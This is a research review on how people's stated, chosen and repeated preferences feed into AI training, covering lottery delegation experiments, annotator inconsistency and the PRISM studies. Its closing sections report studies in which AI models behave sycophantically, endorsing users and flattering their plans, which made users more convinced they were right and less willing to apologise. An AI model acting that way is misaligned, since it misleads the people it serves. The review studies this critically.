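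Participants had some awareness of their own preferences. Their comments about length matched how they rated length, and their priorities matched other people's opinions of the models. The close match between their reasons and their performance ratings is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because they answered both sets of questions at the same time and the wording was nearly the same.

Poor measurement is the better explanation for the 0.00. The text features had little to do with the qualities as people perceived them, so stated priorities had little chance of predicting the weights. Chen and colleagues also didn't have anyone independently judge whether the answers were accurate or safe, so the study can't show whether people who say they want facts favor true answers or only answers that seem factual.

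What people reward also depends on the conversation, and a single importance rating can't capture that variation. Someone can care a great deal about safety and have six conversations in which it never comes up. Kirk and colleagues suggested this as one possible reason why the survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons people gave after each conversation. In conversations about controversial topics, participants rewarded length more and penalised refusal language less than in conversations with no set theme.

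The shortage of data per person is a better explanation for why personal information hardly improved the predictions than for the 0.00 result. The test that produced the 0.00 combined all the participants and didn't require an accurate estimate for each one.

An experiment could test whether people misjudge what they value in an answer or have trouble recognising it. Researchers could vary the accuracy and length of answers independently, and tell half the participants which statements are false. If people who put accuracy first favoured long, inaccurate answers only when they weren't told about the errors, the problem would be recognising accuracy. If they favoured those answers even when told, their stated priority would be a poor description of how they rate answers.

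## Do written instructions or past choices convey a person's preferences better?

Suppose the accountant wants an AI agent, a system that can act without her supervision, to invest her savings. She could give it written instructions, such as "avoid big losses", or show it a record of her past investments. Instructions can cover situations she has never faced, but she may leave something important out. If she shows it a record, she doesn't have to explain her preferences, but many different preferences could account for the same few choices.

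### Thirteen choices and a set of instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with past choices as ways to convey a person's preferences between lotteries. The two economists recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, and 296 finished the study. They excluded six people whose instructions were uninformative, such as "select A", and 23 who had pasted in text that they might not have written themselves, which left 267.

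Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. They also decided whether they would rather rely on an agent that would see their choices or one that would see their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to predict these new choices.

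Participants earned $5 for finishing and about $7 more on average, mostly from a bonus. To set the bonus, a computer randomly picked one of four sets of decisions about the new lotteries: the participant's own, or those of the agent that saw their choices, the agent that saw their instructions, or the agent they had picked. It then drew one of the 13 decisions in that set and played the chosen lottery for real money. This gave participants a reason to choose carefully and write clear instructions. They didn't know that the researchers would compare their new choices with the agents' predictions, so they had no reason to make those choices match their written instructions.

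The table shows how often predictions based on different information matched people's new choices.

| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of AI | 75% |

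The three-point gap between choices and instructions is too consistent to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question in 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, partly because some pairs included a lottery that almost anyone would prefer. Instructions raised that figure by six points and choices raised it by nine.

Just two choices between closely matched lotteries did as well as the written instructions. Two choices in which one lottery was clearly better revealed little about any one person, because people mostly made the same choice.

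### Why the instructions did worse

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. They had Claude write instructions based on each person's 13 choices, giving it the same directions participants had received. An agent that used these instructions was right 73% of the time, not clearly different from the 74% for an agent that used the choices themselves. Claude's instructions used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people's did, while people more often wrote "highest" and "chance".

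This shows that a text can contain nearly all the useful information in 13 choices. It is weaker evidence that people couldn't have written such a text themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239, so some participants may have known what to say but not wanted to write that much. Others may not have noticed any pattern in their choices. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by paying people more for longer instructions, or by showing them Claude's version and asking whether they recognise their own preferences in it.

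The two agents' accuracy differed less when a person's instructions resembled Claude's, but this resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap. When the researchers repeated the study with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the instructions GPT wrote from 13 choices were right only 71% of the time, no better than people's own.

### A pattern that is hard to describe

Six of the 13 pairs tested whether people follow expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. According to the theory, a person assigns each possible prize a number, called a utility. She multiplies each utility by the probability of winning that prize, adds the results, and chooses the lottery with the highest total.

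The following example uses the same probabilities as one of the experiment's questions, with prizes chosen for illustration. Someone chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A: $30 for certain
- B: an 80% chance of $40
- C: a 25% chance of $30
- D: a 20% chance of $40

The second pair is the same as the first, except that every chance of winning is divided by four. Many people choose A from the first pair because they don't want to risk getting nothing, and D from the second because 20% seems almost as good as 25% and the prize is larger. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

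No set of utilities can produce a preference for both A over B and D over C. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $40 be 1, and the utility of $30 be u. Choosing A over B means u is greater than 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. Choosing D over C means 0.25 × u is less than 0.20 × 1, so u is less than 0.8, which contradicts the first choice.

Someone whose choices fit the theory only has to convey how much each prize is worth to her, but someone who chooses A and D also has to explain how she treats probabilities. "Play it safe" would lead an agent to choose C, and "go for the bigger prize" would lead it to choose B. "Take guaranteed money when there is some, otherwise go for the bigger prize" fits all four lotteries, but it doesn't cover the experiment's second round, where the safest lottery offered a 95% chance of the prize instead of a certain one.

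The results fit this explanation. The researchers counted how often each person broke the theory's rules in the first round, from zero to four times. Among people who never broke them, the two agents were about equally accurate. Each violation was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent given instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given past choices.

Some violations may be random errors rather than preferences, since a person who is nearly indifferent between two lotteries may pick either one. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a survey in which 78% of 143 experiments had results consistent with the common ratio effect, but notes that such errors can produce the same results. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid counted the effect only if most people chose A over B and most chose D over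 C, 41% of experiments showed it and 7% showed its reverse. The effect is therefore real, but one instance of it in a person's choices is weak evidence about that person.

### Could people tell which agent was better for them?

The agent that saw past choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, the one that saw instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. The agents disagreed on only a quarter of the lotteries, or about three per person, and one of them had to be right each time. The overall gap in accuracy implies that the agent that saw choices was right in about 57% of these disagreements. If it had the same 57% chance with everyone, luck alone would make it more accurate for about 48% of people and less accurate for 30%, with ties for the rest. The split therefore doesn't show that 28% of people are better at stating their preferences than at revealing them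 through choices.

Excluding ties, 56% of participants had picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not clearly better than chance. Ellis and Huang conclude that people often don't recognise which approach suits them. But if luck often decided which agent was more accurate, nobody could have predicted the result well. Someone who always picked the agent given past choices would have been right only 62% of the time.

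People's expectations are better evidence of misjudgement. Those who picked the instructions expected them to do better than the choices, but on average the instructions did worse. Those who picked the choices were right that the choices would do better, but they greatly overestimated the difference.

When the AI models received both the choices and the instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

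### Would the result hold for moral and social values?

The experiment was well suited to conveying preferences through past choices. Every lottery consists of amounts of money and probabilities, so an agent can easily compare old choices with new ones. The new lotteries were also similar to the old ones. Two differed only in having payments ten times as large, five had slightly altered numbers, and the six that tested expected utility theory kept the structure of the old lotteries but used different probabilities.

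A moral value may be easier to state than to infer. If the accountant refuses to profit from tobacco, she can say so in one sentence. Her past investments would show it only if she had turned down tobacco companies that were otherwise attractive, and even then an agent might conclude that she thought the shares were overpriced. But "invest ethically" could mean many things, and a few examples might explain it better than another paragraph.

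Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, predicted how people would answer questions about politics and society, or judge whether a text was hateful or toxic. A person's earlier answers were the most useful information for these predictions. When an AI model summarised those answers as a short description of the person's values, the description kept more than 70% of the useful information. Because an AI wrote the descriptions, as with Claude's lottery instructions, the result doesn't show how well people would describe their own values.

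*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did use people's own words. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. Another model then predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Its predictions were correct 60.4% of the time with only demographic details, 59.7% with a short paragraph people had written about themselves, 69.4% with the interview, and 72.8% with the interview plus answers to other survey questions. People's own answers two weeks later matched their first ones 79.5% of the time.

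The interviews did not help predict what the same people did in games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. No version of the simulation did better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. What people say about themselves therefore seems to predict their opinions better than their decisions about money. This is partly because talking about one's life is more like answering a survey than making a payment. About one in ten of the survey answers appeared outright in the interviews.

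The failure of the short paragraph suggests that Ellis and Huang's participants might have done better if someone had prompted them to say more. Even a random fifth of each interview gave 67.1% accuracy on the survey questions.

### What people say they want help with

People can also be wrong about what drives their choices in everyday tasks. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle email at work compared pairs of messages and chose the one they would rather have AI help them answer. They then ranked four possible reasons. On average, they ranked urgency first, but it had no overall relationship with their choices. They mostly wanted help with replies that would take a lot of effort to write.

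A rule that followed the stated ranking predicted 57.7% of choices, a rule that weighted all four reasons equally predicted 58.9%, and one with weights based on people's choices predicted 61.3%. The test was somewhat unfair to the stated ranking, because Lai and colleagues gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, although people had ranked the two almost equally, and used the same weights for everyone. Each participant's own ranking might have predicted their choices better. Researchers have made similar comparisons for decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* made one for PRISM and found that stated priorities hardly improved predictions of which answers people would prefer.

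### Instructing an agent to bargain

Ellis and Huang's participants differed in what they wanted as well as in how they wrote. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents to negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000. Participants earned a larger bonus the more of that amount their agents won. They could test their instructions in simulations as often as they liked.

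The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale themselves. Differences in the text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation, and participants' measured characteristics, such as personality, for about 17%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to serve one's goals "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. However, the instructions were also negotiating strategies, so someone with a poor strategy would get a poor result even if the agent understood it fully.

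That seems to have happened in a contest described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), in which participants' agents held more than 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones, although many people had expected a ruthless agent to do best.

Instructions mattered less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly and others told them to start with very low offers, but neither approach clearly led to better prices. The model made more difference, with sellers getting $2.68 more for the same item when Claude Opus 4.5 represented them than when the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. The median price was $12. The sales were all between colleagues, and the sample was too small to rule out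 a modest effect of the instructions.

### Letting the AI ask

In Project Deal, one employee's AI agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly from an interview of less than ten minutes, but it couldn't check with him before buying.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether questions convey people's preferences better than written instructions. They had GPT-4 predict which articles people would want to read, when people would consider it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses people thought a website should accept. Some of the 388 participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or judging examples it generated.

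Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three subjects, and people didn't find them more tiring. The questions helped because people forget some cases when they write. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". GPT-4 asked one person about stealing bread to feed a starving child, and then about stealing it when the thief could afford bread but found the shop closed. The person approved of the first theft and condemned the second, a distinction that a short paragraph could easily have missed. But the advantage of questions was not statistically significant for these moral judgements, since each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject.

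Later systems try to choose more informative questions. Some questions reveal more about a person's preferences than others, which is why Ellis and Huang's agent learned more from two difficult lottery choices than from two easy ones. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), a statistical method selects the most informative question and a language model puts it into ordinary words. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete profile of a user, remove the answers one at a time, and train a model to ask the questions that would recover them.

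An agent also has to know when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten AI models in 156 situations where they could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All ten asked less often when they had to carry out a task themselves than when they judged whether a proposed action should go ahead. But they followed explicit rules almost perfectly. If the accountant writes "check with me before you spend more than $1,000", her agent will probably do so, but it wouldn't learn from a record of her past investments that she wants to be asked.

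## Do people give the same answer twice?

Suppose the accountant compares the same two chatbot replies on Monday and Thursday, and picks a different one each time. Developers often collect only one judgement of each pair, so they would record her Monday choice and miss the change. To find out how common this is, researchers have asked people the same question several times. One researcher also secretly swapped people's answers to see whether they would notice.

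### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life to be gained and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and people could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

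Six choices appeared twice in every session, so each person saw them six to ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients to make the repeats harder to recognise. For each repeated choice, they calculated:

stability = times the person gave her more common answer / times she saw the choice

Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8. The paper's formula gives the share of answers that match the person's usual one, although one sentence in the paper describes the score as the share that differ from it. The minimum is 0.5, but someone who answered by flipping a coin all ten times would average about 0.62, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

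On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured one patient. In one such case, A would gain 15 years of life and B only 10, but B was better on the other seven features. People changed their answers more often when the features were evenly split. In one case, A had waited longer, could work more hours, had a healthier weight and had no convictions, while B had more children to support, would gain more years, drank less and was less likely to reject the organ.

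If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers chosen at random will conflict more often than that. For example, someone who picks A eight times and B twice has given ten answers, which form 45 pairs. The answers differ in 16 of those pairs, or about 36%.

People changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult, weighed more features, or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But random error would also produce more changes in difficult choices, because a small error can change the answer when someone finds two options almost equally good.

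The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave each feature in each session. The most consistent people tended to rely more on their favourite feature as the sessions went on. The least consistent people's weights kept shifting. Some of these shifts may not be real, because 60 choices are not many for estimating eight weights, and a person who answers erratically will seem to change her priorities even if she hasn't.

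The participants had no medical role and made hypothetical choices over days rather than years. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but did not complete three valid sessions. If they were less careful than those who stayed, the study underestimates how often people change their answers.

### The factors people said they used

At the end of the fifth session, people rated and ranked how much each feature had influenced them, and could describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that people's choices implied.

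The ratings matched people's choices least well among those who chose most consistently. These people said that several features had influenced them, but only a few seemed to determine their choices. The difference between groups was of borderline statistical significance, and the groups did not clearly differ in the rankings or written descriptions.

These people may have overstated how many features they considered, but a feature can also matter without often deciding the outcome. Someone might always save the patient with more years to gain and use waiting time only to break ties. She could truthfully name both features, but if ties are rare, her choices would show almost no effect of waiting time.

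### Judging the same AI answers three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

When people compared the same two answers again, they preferred the same one 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The 59% comes from only 29 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 74%. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and left them out when they tested their reward model.

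The 68% is similar to the result for the less stable kidney choices. If everyone gave their usual answer 80% of the time, two answers would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). With only ten people, the close match is partly luck. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.

### Defending an answer one didn't choose

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with one she rejected, then ask her to explain her choice. In a well-known 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the same kind of experiment with AI answers.

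Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After each of ten choices, they were shown one answer, told they had chosen it, and asked why it was better. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected.

Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all four. Their explanations fell into four groups:

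- 35.5% were too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it".
- 34.5% described the answer the participant had originally chosen.
- 21% described the swapped answer.
- 9% pointed out the swap.

One participant was judging answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". They chose the answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

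Such cases made up only about a fifth of the total. More often, people described the answer they had really chosen, perhaps because they remembered their reason and typed it without rereading the page. They had a reason for their choice, even though they missed the swap. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had never pointed one out but described them in a questionnaire at the end. These nine may have taken the swaps for a fault in the website, or the questionnaire may have made them suspicious.

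The sample was small, the texts were unfamiliar, and the choices had no consequences. Many of the pairs were probably hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The accountant would surely notice if someone swapped the job she had accepted for the one she had turned down, because that choice mattered to her.

The experiment also doesn't show that the recorded choices were wrong, because participants made them before the swap. Failing to notice a swap doesn't mean that someone would choose differently on another day, and Wu lists repeat testing as a subject for future research.

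Wu also reversed some of the dataset's labels to test how wrong labels affect reward models. With 10% reversed at random, a small reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were reversed, compared with about 33% for a larger model. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%. But that test made every label on the close pairs wrong, whereas an annotator who picked at random would get about half of them right.

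### Responses that may not be preferences

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when researchers repeated a political question months later. Such answers are called non-attitudes, because the person has no real opinion on the question. Psychologists later found that people also form many preferences while answering, and that these "constructed preferences" depend on how the question is asked. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each one. They also choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate.

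Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' responses include both and propose four categories. Each example consists of two or more ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, that one PRISM participant gave to the same reply.

| Category | What happened | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
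| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the task, or the procedure is faulty | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the procedure or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be good: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

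The researchers searched PRISM for cases in which a person had rated an identical reply from the same model to the same message more than once. In 44 cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artefacts and one (2%) as a genuine preference.

These percentages apply only to ratings that conflicted, so they don't show that 57% of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes. In a broader set of 683 near-identical cases, 20% of the pairs of ratings differed by 15 points or more.

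Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar messages but often different replies. PRISM participants rated up to four replies to each opening message, so many of those conflicts may just mean that they liked one reply better than another.

The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of what people could care about. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 conflicts over such messages as non-attitudes.

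Some of these conflicts may have come from PRISM's design. After the opening message, participants saw two replies from the same model at each turn, and a model could easily write the same reply to "thank you" twice. Someone might rate one copy 100 and leave the other's slider untouched. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a rating of exactly 50, which fits this explanation if the sliders started in the middle. If participants did leave those sliders alone, these cases are measurement artefacts and not evidence about whether the person had a preference.

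### What happened when researchers removed inconsistent annotators

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

They did not measure inconsistency by asking people to rate the same request twice. Instead, they grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

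inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of the same number of her ratings picked at random

Variance measures how spread out the ratings are. Suppose one annotator rates four requests about self-harm 90, 90, 95 and 95, and another rates them 10, 30, 70 and 95. If their other ratings are equally spread out, the second annotator counts as less consistent. But she may be distinguishing a request for first-aid advice from one for instructions, and might give the same ratings next week.

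The researchers then split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and simulated many five-person panels. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7%). That makes 28 changes in total, or 18.7% of 150, which may be the source of the 18.6%. If so, removing the less consistent half changed only 11% of the verdicts.

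Even that figure may be higher than ordinary data would give, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, for which a small change in ratings can reverse a majority.

The more consistent half also rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13.2 points. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases results in one direction instead of cancelling out. But part of the link may come from how inconsistency is measured, because someone who rates everything about self-harm near 100 will have a high average and a low inconsistency score for that theme. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

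### Does averaging solve the problem?

Many judgements are stable, including the easier kidney choices. A developer could argue that random errors in the rest cancel out over many judgements. Even when each pair has only one label, a reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons.

Answers that look unreliable can still reveal a preference. Suppose someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, and each choice is independent. Two of their choices would match only 62.5% of the time, but a majority of five would favour A about 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 97% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a preference like this carries information and can be worth training on.

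Group averages are often highly repeatable. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. The results from two random halves of the judgements agreed closely (0.966 without advertising labels and 0.975 with them, where 1 is perfect). In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), a new group of participants rated 30 items that others had already rated. Their average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.98, and at 0.97 when another group saw slightly different wording. These results show that a group's average would be similar if it were made up of other people, but not that each person would repeat their own answer.

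Averaging people's answers doesn't remove an error that most of them share. Ghafouri and colleagues paired *PluriHarms* requests that they considered equivalent but that used different words, and compared people's ratings of the two. In one pair, both requests asked how to find security weaknesses in an app. 22% of people gave the two requests ratings more than 30 points apart, but the group averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. In another pair, both requests asked how to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Here 24% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Asking more people would only have given a more precise estimate of that drop. The drop may not be an error, because the second request mentioned increasing the reactor's power output, which some people may have thought sounded more legitimate.

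The effect of non-attitudes (answers from people who have no view) also depends on whether they are random. Suppose 60% of annotators have a view and choose reply A 80% of the time, while the other 40% have no view and pick at random. A wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%, of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons ranks A first but underestimates how strongly people with a view prefer it. If everyone without a view instead picks the longer reply, and B is longer, A wins only 48% of the comparisons and the reward model ranks B first.

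### Telling noise from a change of mind

When someone gives two different answers, researchers can't tell from those answers alone what caused the change. Further questions could separate the main possibilities.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary around a usual one, as much within an hour as over a week | Repeat the identical question soon afterwards and again later |
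| Context | Answers follow the wording, the order or the other options | Change one of these at random and keep the rest the same |
| Change of mind | The answer changes and stays changed | Repeat the question on several dates and ask the person why |
| No preference | Answers are close to random | Repeat the question and offer "no preference" as an answer |

Suppose two people each answer the same kidney question ten times. One answers AAAAAABBBB and the other AABABBAABA. Both picked A six times, so both have a stability score of 0.6. But the first seems to have changed her mind, while the second seems to be wavering. If the first person's answers had come in random order, all the As would have come before or after all the Bs only about 1% of the time.

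Keswani and colleagues repeated choices both within a session and across sessions, so their design suits this test well. If people changed their answers as often within 20 minutes as between days, random error would be the likelier explanation. The stability score combines both kinds of repeat, so it can't show whether they did.

Even if a change lasts, it may not be one an AI should follow. People who relied on fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow changes that come from working out what matters and probably ignore those that come from tiredness, but that no one can tell the two apart from choices alone. They suggest also collecting people's reasons and, in some cases, pointing out their inconsistencies. If the accountant switches to the reply about her parents because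 her father has had a fall, her Thursday choice is the better guide. If she can't say why she switched, a developer might do better to treat the two replies as equally good.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add only $250 to the cost. They recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat so that people don't just give the answer they remember. Repeat testing would identify people who answer almost at random, but it could not distinguish someone with no preference from someone who forms a new one each time.

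## Is what people choose good evidence of what they value?

People can make the same choice every time and still regret it. Suppose an accountant tells a chatbot that she wants blunt advice, but whenever it drafts two replies, she picks the one that praises her plan. Her choices are consistent but conflict with what she said, so a developer has to decide which is better evidence of what she values.

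### Choices, statements or reflection

Some researchers would trust her choices over what she says. She can say that she values bluntness without giving anything up, and saying so may make her look good. A choice often means giving something up, as when she takes the job in the city and moves away from her parents. People may also find it hard to describe what drives them. In the lottery experiment, past choices predicted new ones slightly better than people's written instructions did.

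Others would trust what a person says she values over what she chooses, because choices reflect impulse and circumstance. She may pick a flattering reply over a blunt one because she is tired, or because the blunt one was badly written. She can also describe an option that nobody has offered her.

The remaining option is to ask what she endorses after reflection. If she saw a record of every time she had picked praise, she might decide that it was a weakness and ask the chatbot to stop, or she might decide that she needs encouragement more than criticism. Either way, she would be using information that a single click or sentence leaves out.

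People usually have to give something up when they take a job or buy something, which is a reason to trust those choices over what people say they value. That reason applies less to AI training, because people usually give up nothing when they pick a reply in a study.

### What PRISM participants chose two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the original PRISM participants returned for the experiment described in *PRISM-X*. They discussed four subjects, including their emotional wellbeing. For each subject, they wrote an opening message, saw replies from four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side, ranked and rated them, and gave the most they would pay per week for each. They didn't know which model was which, and the payments were hypothetical.

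All four models were versions of the open model Llama. The first was the original. The second had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had the same kind of training but also learned settings for each person from that person's ratings. The fourth had no extra training but received a written profile of the person.

| Model | Favourite first reply | Odds of ranking first, relative to original | Rating (0–100), relative to original | Weekly price, relative to original |
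|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled and personal training | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Written profile | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Ratings from 2023 helped produce models that the same people preferred two years later, which is good evidence that ratings are more than noise. Personal training added only about 1.5 points to the average rating. The researchers suggest that people's preferences overlap enough for pooled training to suit most of them, and also that people may have returned to their old topics, in which case pooled training would already have suited them.

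Models given written profiles did worse than models given no profile, largely because their replies were shorter. The models were also small, so the result doesn't show that profiles would fail with a leading model.

Training changed how the models behaved. Another AI model scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two models trained on PRISM ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity (giving concrete advice that fits the person).

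People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after the researchers accounted for length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed in the models gives an estimate of its contribution to their ratings. Specificity would account for about 2.2 points, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7, out of a gap of about 7 points between the trained models and the others. Sycophancy was therefore a real but fairly small part of the models' appeal. These estimates are rough because the researchers didn't vary the traits separately, and a reply that agrees with someone may also be better in other ways.

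The study also compared what people said about the models with what they did. Only 30% to 39% of the time was the model they ranked or rated highest also the one they had messaged first or written to most, compared with the 25% expected from two random picks among four models. But someone may write more to a chatbot because it keeps misunderstanding her, so her behaviour isn't necessarily better evidence of what she wants than what she says.

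### Do people prefer an AI that agrees with them?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI over eight turns. The AI endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done.

People rated the endorsing AI's answers about 9% higher and were about 13% more willing to return to it. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

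The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference came from the endorsement and how much from the disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral AI, using a second AI to remove any validating language from the replies. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. The experiment measured different outcomes from the earlier study, but the result suggests that disapproval may have caused part of the difference in that study.

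In another experiment, 500 people described a personal problem and had short conversations about it with three AIs: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than people who chose the others to say that the AI they picked understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

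Their choice is therefore good evidence that they wanted to feel understood, but poor evidence that the advice was better. It also conflicts somewhat with what people said beforehand in a separate survey, where they considered emotional support much less important in a conversation with an AI than in one with somebody close to them.

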